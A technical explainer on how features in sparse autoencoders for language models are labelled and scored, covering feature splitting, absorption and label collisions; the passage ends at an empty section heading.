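# Contrastive and hierarchical descriptions of features in sparse dictionaries

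## What is a sparse dictionary feature, and how does it get its label?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components chosen from a very large set. Each component is called a feature, and the full set is called a dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes through its internal parts. Training gives each feature an index number and a direction but no name, so researchers usually have a second language model write a short description, called a label. That model is normally given one feature at a time. Contrastive and hierarchical descriptions also cover how the feature differs from similar ones, which broader feature it falls under, and what group it belongs to. This matters when several features in a dictionary have similar descriptions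 if each is described separately.

### Activations, encoder and decoder

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each entry in the vector is a neuron, and most neurons don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text.

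An SAE is a method for finding such directions. The notation here follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with slightly simpler symbols. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either silent or active with some positive strength. That strength is the feature's activation. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from whichever features are active:

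$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\,\Big]$$

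The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, while the sum penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Without the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each token. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions.

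Neither term of the loss depends on what features mean or encourages them to be far apart, so two features can have almost the same decoder direction. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar meanings tend to have small angles between them, which is why later work often uses decoder cosine to find a feature's neighbours.

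The width of a dictionary, $F$, is the number of features in it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical range. Very few features are active at once, with an average of under 300 per token in all three Claude dictionaries. About 65% of the features in the widest Claude dictionary were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the narrowest.

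Peng and colleagues distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a numerical value, while a concept is a quality that a text may or may not have. A feature is interpretable if its values follow the presence of a single concept, but the match is often loose. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The label "The Golden Gate Bridge" therefore describes the strongest activations well but is incomplete for the weaker ones.

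### From activating texts to a label

The standard method for labelling predates SAEs. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 and then to score those explanations. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features later that year. Most people now build on the version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025).

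To label features, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in chunks of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature was active. For the feature in question, the activating passages contain phrases such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Some features provide fewer examples. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, about 30% of features were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample, compared with around 10% in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the same model.

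A language model, called the explainer, then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and showed it 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each example. They told it to summarise the common pattern briefly and not to list alternatives. For this feature, it wrote that the tokens are prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

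The three phrases above all concern going back, but the label covers almost any kind of movement. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, repeats a warning from the OpenAI work that language models often write summaries that are too broad or generic.

Other pipelines change the explainer's input. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces example texts with the feature's decoder direction, which it injects into a language model fine-tuned to describe such directions. Its default model, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed with existing labels on 56% of a test set restricted to features with high-quality labels. Those labels came from activating texts, so the figure measures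 agreement between two methods rather than correctness.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The last step is to score the label. A scorer, also a language model, must use only the label to predict where the feature is active in new text. Three tests are the most common.

Simulation is the oldest. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}$ and the true activations $a$, pooled over all tokens $t$:

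$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The texts are usually a mixture of the feature's strongest examples and random ones.

Detection asks for less. The scorer reads whole passages and judges, for each, whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues argue that this yes-or-no question is the more important one, because an SAE feature is silent nearly all the time. They test each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, taking ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range so that weak activations count as much as strong ones. A convenient summary is balanced accuracy:

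$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of non-activating texts rejected}\big)$$

Guessing gives a detection score of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues measured a median score of 0.51 when they assigned labels to features at random, and 0.74 with the proper labels for the wider Gemma dictionary.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and makes the same yes-or-no judgement about whether those tokens fit the label. The worked examples in the two prompts use a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the fuzzing prompt, a passage with "tight end" marked counts as correct, but a passage about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked does not. The answer key for detection is a little uneven, because a passage about tackles and guards counts as a match and one about a defensive end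 does not, though the label gives no obvious reason to treat them differently.

The three tests can give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues report that the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label is enough to judge whether a marked word is the right sort, but such verbs occur in almost any passage, so it doesn't help predict which passages activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to guess which part of the address activated the feature.

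It is still unclear how far to trust the scores. Across 81 labels, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing tracked human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This supports using fuzzing to sort good labels from bad across many features, but detection seems better suited to comparing two wordings for the same feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded labels without changing their meaning and measured how consistently features kept their scores, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Detection scored 0.82 and 0.93 on two models, while fuzzing scored 0.24 and 0.27. However, detection's consistency fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with a fresh random draw of activating examples. Mean scores were much more stable than scores for single features, so a comparison of labelling methods needs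 many features and must score both methods on the same texts.

Fuzzing also has a flaw in how pipelines build its test items, which can often be answered correctly without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. A rule based only on the number of marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while language models given the label averaged 0.838. Chen found little sign that the models were using a related cue, the position of the marks, though very few items could have revealed it. For this subject, detection is the safer of the two methods.

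### What the choice of examples does to a label

The label depends on which part of the feature's activation range the 40 examples come from. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on the strongest examples with labels based on samples from the whole range. Labels from the strongest examples were narrower and more concise. They were better for ruling out non-activating texts but worse for recognising weak activations. Labels from the whole range covered more of what the feature responds to but could be too broad to mean anything.

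Two of their features show that sampling from the whole activation range can improve a label or make it worse. For the first feature, the explainer used the top examples to write a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Samples from the whole range showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the wider label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The second feature responds to food, often leftovers. The label written from the top examples identified this and scored 0.89. The label written from the whole range instead described prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, and scored 0.54, barely above chance.

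Across more than 500 features, the median detection score was 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with either kind of whole-range sampling. Individual features showed large differences in opposite directions, so I would not take the similar medians as a sign that the choice is harmless. Some later work combines the two approaches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range.

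Cost explains much of the labelling pipeline's design. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs about $200 per million features, and that scoring them costs more. For 100,000 features, with 100 texts each and Llama 70B as scorer, they estimate $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation, depending on whether the scorer predicts all tokens at once or one by one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most expensive option would cost $219,100. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had earlier estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using previous methods. These estimates rest on different set-ups and on prices that have since changed, but the drop of two orders of magnitude made it practical to label whole dictionaries.

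### Isolated and relational labels

The methods described so far label each feature in isolation, because the explainer is given one feature's examples and no information about the other features. Adding random non-activating texts does not change this, since they represent language in general rather than any particular competing feature.

Suppose a dictionary contains three features to do with music. (The example is invented.)

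| Feature | Active on | Isolated label | Relational label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Instruments of any kind | Musical instruments | Musical instruments in general; the broader feature over B and C |
| B | Violins, cellos, violas | Musical instruments and performance | Bowed string instruments, not plucked ones |
| C | Guitars, harps, banjos | References to musical instruments | Plucked string instruments, not bowed ones |

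The isolated labels are all true, and each would probably score well on detection, because a random non-activating text seldom mentions an instrument. (Harder tests use texts that activate a similar feature.) But someone looking for the violin feature could not find it from those labels.

Relational labels use three kinds of relation. The first is contrast, which distinguishes features that are easily confused, such as B for bowed strings and C for plucked strings. The second is between parent and child, where the parent is the broader feature. A is the parent of B and C, which are siblings. The third is membership in a family, a group of related features with a common description. The description here might be "musical instruments, with separate features for bowed and plucked strings". A family doesn't need a parent, so B and C would still be a family if A were missing from the dictionary.

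In real dictionaries, a concept may split into several features with no clear boundary between them, and a broad feature may fail to activate exactly where a narrower one activates instead. Kim and colleagues point out that any evaluation that takes features one at a time will miss these faulty splits, because each half looks sensible alone. But comparing every pair of features is impractical, since a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs. Any relational method must therefore start by selecting the few features worth comparing.

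## Why does one dictionary hold several features that seem to mean the same thing?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noticed that features form clusters, which grow as the dictionary gets wider. A broad feature in a dictionary of 512 features often had several narrower counterparts with similar decoder directions in dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384. They called this feature splitting. It explains many of the similar features in a wide dictionary, but others have different causes, and a label that is correct for one cause can be wrong for another.

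### Feature splitting

The best-known example of splitting is the San Francisco feature. Templeton and colleagues found one such feature in their dictionary of 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The eleven have directions close to the original but stand for more specific things. We see splitting by comparing dictionaries, but the resulting features are all in the larger one, so someone labelling its features one at a time could write "San Francisco" eleven times and be roughly right each time.

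Part of the explanation is that a wider dictionary has room for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that are ever active). The widest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so its threshold is around one mention in 12 million words. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

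Extra width also adds concepts that a narrower dictionary misses. Both of the wider Claude dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near San Francisco, and the narrowest has nothing similar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish features that add new information from those that repeat what a narrower dictionary already has. They took features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small and added each to a dictionary of 768. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried new information. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information already in the narrower dictionary. Features with a decoder cosine below 0.7 to everything in the narrower dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above it tended to make it worse. The team set the cut-off at 0.4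 for dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, however, so no single cosine threshold can establish that two features share a concept in every dictionary.

Splitting can be harmless. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the same Gemma model, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Either feature alone misses many L words, but each is easy to label accurately. To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier for "starts with L" on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.

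### Absorption

The same experiment revealed a kind of splitting that is much harder to describe. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters because the right answer is always clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a single direction in the activations. The probes showed whether the activations contained information about the first letter, and the researchers could then check whether a feature represented it.

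In a dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, and an explainer would find no reason in its strongest examples to doubt that label. But it does not activate on "short", a word the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, activates instead.

Feature 1085 also makes up for the missing feature. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect, but it made no significant difference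 once they had removed the S direction from the feature.

They named this absorption, meaning that a broad feature fails to fire where a narrower feature has taken over its role. Their absorption rate is the fraction of the words the probe gets right that every feature for the letter misses and a single other feature accounts for. Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where several features share the role or the broad feature still fires weakly.

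It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the prompt, so removing a feature at the word itself changes little. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, fixes this by measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction instead of removing features.

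### Why training rewards it

Absorption follows from the penalty on activity. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for a parent concept, such as "starts with S", and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for a child concept, such as "short". The child never occurs without the parent, so the model's activation is either $\mathbf{p}$ or $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. Suppose both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the child occurs in 10% of the parent's cases.

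The natural solution has one feature for each concept. On "short", both are active with strength 1 and the decoder adds $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. Under absorption, the child feature's decoder direction becomes $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, so it can rebuild the whole activation alone. The parent feature's encoder becomes $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$. On an ordinary S word this gives 1, as before, but on "short" it gives $(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}) = 1-1 = 0$. Reconstruction is perfect either way, and only the amount of activity differs:

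| Input | Share of the parent's cases | Active units, separate features | Active units, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without child | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent with child | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Intermediate solutions are possible too. If the child's direction takes in a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's, the parent feature is active on "short" with strength $1-\delta$, and the average activity is

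$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (2-\delta) = 1.1 - 0.1\,\delta.$$

Every step towards full absorption lowers the loss. The loss given earlier also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. With this factor included, the loss for full absorption is about 1.04, which is still lower than 1.1. Dictionaries that keep only the $K$ largest activations have no such penalty, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²R* that the incentive for absorption remains, because it frees one of the $K$ places for another feature.

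This shows that absorption lowers the training loss, but not that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using four artificial concepts and an SAE with four features. One concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer concepts could occur only alongside the common one, absorption appeared for that pair but did not affect the other two features.

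Variations on this test produced milder forms of absorption. When the parent concept varied in strength, its feature often stayed active alongside the child feature, but at around a fifth of its usual activation. When the child concept occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fell to about two-thirds of its usual strength in cases where both concepts were present. Under partial absorption, a feature's label is still true, but its strength is a poor guide to how much of the concept is present.

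### Definitions by sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes these phenomena in one notation by treating concepts and features as sets of inputs. A concept $C$ is the set of inputs that have some property, and $\theta$ is the set of inputs that activate a feature. One concept is the parent of another if its set contains the other's. Ideally, the features' sets would be nested in the same way.

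- **Splitting** replaces a broad feature $\theta$ with narrower ones that cover the same inputs and hardly overlap: $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$, with $\theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing$ for any two of them.
- **Absorption** occurs when $C_{\text{child}} \subset C_{\text{parent}}$ but the parent's feature misses part of the child concept: $\mu(C_{\text{child}} \setminus \theta_{\text{parent}}) > 0$, where $\mu$ is the probability of drawing an input from that set.
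- **A feature family** is a group of features that are sometimes all active on the same input: $\theta_1 \cap \dots \cap \theta_r \neq \varnothing$.

The definition of absorption is broader than Chanin and colleagues' because it counts any gap in the parent feature, including plain errors. Across 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that absorption correlated at 0.95 with gaps that another feature fills, but at only 0.15 with gaps of all kinds. A gap is therefore weak evidence of absorption until someone finds the feature that fills it.

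Under this definition, features form a family if they fire together on even one input. Features from a clean split never fire together, so they do not qualify. The features for bowed and plucked strings in the earlier example could fail this test, although grouping by decoder direction might well put them together.

Real features also fit the parent-child picture less neatly than "short" suggests. Zhang and colleagues took the narrowest feature that was active on 70% of a letter's tokens as that letter's feature, and only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. In one dictionary, the S feature responds to something like "an s near the start". It misses 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of those activate a feature for the fragment "st", which also responds to "estanding". Almost none of the absorbing features were nested with their parent. This is partly by construction,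 since the parent is inactive where they take over, but about half of the tokens that activate them did not start with the letter. A parent's exceptions may therefore have no simple description, even when the features responsible have reasonable labels.

### Four sources of look-alikes

Two features with the same isolated label may be related in any of four ways, and each calls for different wording.

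| Source | How the features behave | What a correct label states |
|---|---|---|
| True subdivision | Each is active on its own part of a broader concept | The part: "starts with lowercase l" |
| Absorption | The broader one is silent where the narrower one is active | For the parent, its exceptions: "starts with S, except 'short'". For the child, what it has taken over: "the word 'short', including its first letter" |
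| Redundancy | Both carry the same information, with no meaningful boundary | The same concept for both, and the fact that they overlap |
| Different functions | Both are active on similar text but change the model's output differently | The trigger and the effect |

True subdivision is the simplest case, because the missing information is in the activating texts. An explainer that sees examples from both L features should notice the difference in capitals. Under absorption, the parent feature's exceptions are harder to find because no activating example contains them. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing any feature that has a parent's label on texts for each of its child concepts, and flagging the texts on which it does not activate. Labeling the child feature requires another kind of evidence. Examples for feature 1085 show only the word "short", and researchers had to intervene on the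 model to show that the feature also supplies the first letter.

An explainer asked how two near-duplicate features differ will probably name a difference, whether or not one exists. An explainer can also miss a real difference. One of three features for base64, a way of writing data as text, looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it. It is therefore best to call features redundant only after a search for differences between them has failed.

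Some features are only partly redundant because they combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A wider dictionary can have nine features, such as "blue square" and "blue circle", with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine, although they add no information. When the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a real GPT-2 dictionary, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A label for such a feature has to name the combination, since any one part would also fit many of its neighbours.

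No dictionary width seems likely to remove look-alike features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that narrower dictionaries give a summary of that set. Leask and colleagues found that wider dictionaries capture features that narrower ones miss, but also merge concepts that narrower ones keep separate. They recommend choosing a width to suit the task.

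Differences in features' effects on the model's output are the easiest to overlook, because the standard pipeline shows the explainer only what activates a feature. In one of the 16,384-feature dictionaries from 2023, two features are narrower versions of a broader feature for "the" in mathematical prose. One raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup", and the other raises the probability of "gauge" and "Lagrangian". The description "the word 'the' in technical writing" would fit both. The two features also activate on texts about different topics, but the predicted words make the contrast much clearer.

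However, small differences in output can be noise. Bricken and colleagues compared two features from separately trained models, both active on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted a full stop as the next token, and the negative correlation came from tokens that were unlikely to follow. A label that describes a feature's effects should therefore mention only the strongest ones.

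### How much do newer training methods help?

Several training methods aim to reduce absorption and redundancy. Jin and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 features and five training runs per method. Batch TopK, the baseline, keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries, and OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions. Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, pairs each feature with the one whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. It adds a penalty that grows with their similarity and is lower when one feature represents a concept throughout the batch than when two share it.

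| Method | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Mean cosine to nearest neighbour | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.931 |

All three alternatives at least halve absorption, and Matryoshka cuts it by a factor of five. Jin and colleagues favour C²R because Matryoshka reconstructs the model's activations less well, but the gap is small (0.960 against 0.963 on a score where 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged). That loss seems acceptable for someone who mainly wants reliable parent features. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the variation between runs. Splitting was already rare on this task, at about 1.1 features per letter, so the table gives little evidence about whether these methods would merge eleven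 San Francisco features.

Merging them might not be desirable. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are similar. When they applied it to all pairs of features instead of just nearest neighbours, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse. Allowing more features to be active at once has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues found that as dictionaries became less sparse, the chance of a parent being active alongside its child rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99, but by the last stage single features were responding to several unrelated things.

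First letters are also a narrow test, but they remain the usual one. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, uses the same task and the same 0.03 threshold for splits. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench, leaves out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one fault and is not meant to capture overall quality. It is still unclear how well the absorption measure carries over to concepts such as cities or emotions.

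The last column gives detection scores for isolated labels, measured on 15 unseen texts per feature. These scores differ by at most 0.001, and Chanin found that differences below 0.016 on SAEBench's version of this test are unreliable when each score comes from a single run. Absorption can fall by a factor of five without visibly changing the label scores, probably because so few of the 15 texts contain a word that a parent feature skips.

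## How often do different features end up with the same label?

Two features collide when they have the same label, or labels that a reader could not tell apart, even if both labels are accurate. "Plural nouns" may be true of a hundred features, but a reader won't know which one it refers to. The clearest count of collisions is in McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). Of 722 features with hand-written labels, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. Researchers had picked these features for their part in a few narrow tasks, so the figure is easy to misread. There is less evidence on machine-written labels, but it suggests that identical labels are less of a problem there than differently worded labels that still don't distinguish the features.

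### A count of hand-written labels

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) wrote the labels in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for features of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The labels average about three words. The 722 features have only 235 different labels. Of these, 129 apply to one feature each, and the other 106 cover the remaining 593 features. Eleven labels cover 40% of the features.

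The table lists some of the most common labels. A site is one component of one layer, such as the output of its attention mechanism, and each model has a separate dictionary for every site.

| Label | Features | Sites | Features per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 2.4 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 | 3.0 |
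| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 | 2.0 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |

McCann reports that the average label covers 3.07 features, which is 722 divided by 235. This is an average over labels, so a label that appears once counts as much as "plural nouns". Someone who is looking at a feature will usually want to know how many features share its label, and that requires an average over features. If $n_a$ features have label $a$, and there are $N$ features in total, the average is

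$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2.$$

The fifteen largest groups alone bring the average group size for a randomly chosen feature to 20.2, and the smaller ones raise it to about 22. That is about seven times the headline average.

### Descriptive resolution

McCann also measures how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of $N$ features takes $\log_2 N$ bits. For someone who has read label $a$, there are $n_a$ candidates left, and picking out one of those takes another $\log_2 n_a$ bits. Descriptive resolution is the difference, averaged over features:

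$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $F$ is a feature chosen at random and $A$ is its label. The resolution is highest, at $\log_2 N$, when every feature has its own label, and zero when all features share one label.

Take eight features whose labels put them into groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Without labels, it takes 3 bits to identify a feature. Half of the features are in the group of four and need 2 more bits after the label, a quarter are in the group of two and need 1 more, and the last two need none:

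$$I = 3 - \left(\tfrac{4}{8}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0\right) = 3 - 1.25 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of McCann's 722 features takes 9.50 bits, of which the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. This percentage makes the labels seem more precise than they are because the scale is logarithmic. The remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely features. Seven is lower than the average group size of 22 because the logarithm gives less weight to very large groups. Even so, the label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

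Part of the shortfall comes from having too few labels. Even if the 235 labels covered equal numbers of features, they would provide only $\log_2 235 = 7.88$ bits, 1.62 bits short of the total. The other 1.23 bits are missing because the annotators used some labels far more than others.

The percentage also depends on how many features are in the sample. If every group in the small example doubles in size, giving 16 features in groups of 8, 4, 2 and 2, the labels still supply 1.75 bits, but that is now 44% of the total instead of 58%. Resolution is 61.8% for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia, a difference McCann attributes largely to the sample having more Gemma features about the same few things. For similar reasons, the 70% figure is unlikely to hold for a whole dictionary.

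### What the hand-labelled sample can support

Marks and colleagues wanted to know which features cause a model to predict, for example, "has" rather than "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees", so they did not need to tell every feature apart. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and estimated how much the model's prediction would change if one feature took its value from the other sentence. They call the set of features with the largest effects a circuit. Four of their tasks concern subject-verb agreement. The others are a classifier for professions and two behaviours found automatically, continuing a numbered sequence and predicting "to" before a verb.

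So it is no surprise that "plural nouns" is the most common label. The Gemma dictionaries alone contain over a million features, but the method picks out only a few hundred that help with a handful of tasks, most of which involve grammatical number. The circuits for two of these tasks, agreement across a relative clause ("that the teacher sees") and across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars"), share more than 85% of their features.

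A random sample of 722 features would probably contain far fewer collisions, but it would not give the right rate for a full dictionary either. Suppose one in every 10,000 pairs of features shares a label. A sample of 722 would then contain about 26 such pairs, and most of its features would look unique. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, each feature would share its label with 13 others on average. Measuring a useful collision rate requires a complete dictionary, or at least a comparison of each sampled feature with all of its neighbours.

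The annotators' purpose also affects the wording. Marks and colleagues use short labels in their summary diagrams, which is enough for grouping features by role under headings such as "noun number detectors" and "verb form discriminators". They warn that labels may vary between annotators and tasks. They also wrote separate notes on 70 of the features, and 39 of these include a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Some of the "plural nouns" features have notes about algebra or scientific contexts, and others have notes about several languages or about predicting "are" and "were". The annotators noticed differences that they left out of the labels, so at least some of these collisions were avoidable.

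Many collisions are between features in different dictionaries. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 span at least two layers. McCann correctly argues that these labels must refer to distinct features, but a layer and an index number already distinguish those features. Readers are also unlikely to confuse a Gemma feature with a Pythia feature. Collisions within a dictionary are a bigger problem because the features that share a label all appear in the same list.

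Many features in the sample also share a label with others from the same dictionary. All ten "she" features are at one site, and the 101 "plural nouns" features are at 18 sites, so several must come from the same dictionary. The fifteen most common labels account for about 2.2 of the 2.85 missing bits. Adding the site to these labels would recover at most 1.4 of those 2.2 bits and leave at least 0.8, even if each label's features were spread evenly across its sites.

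McCann counts only exact matches, which makes collisions look rarer than they are. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels, though they seem to mean the same thing and together cover 41 features. McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, 747 in total, and mentions one duplicate, but analyzes only 722. This small discrepancy is unlikely to change the overall picture. The study gives good evidence that people reuse short labels heavily for features with similar roles, but much weaker evidence about how often collisions occur in general.

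### Machine-written labels

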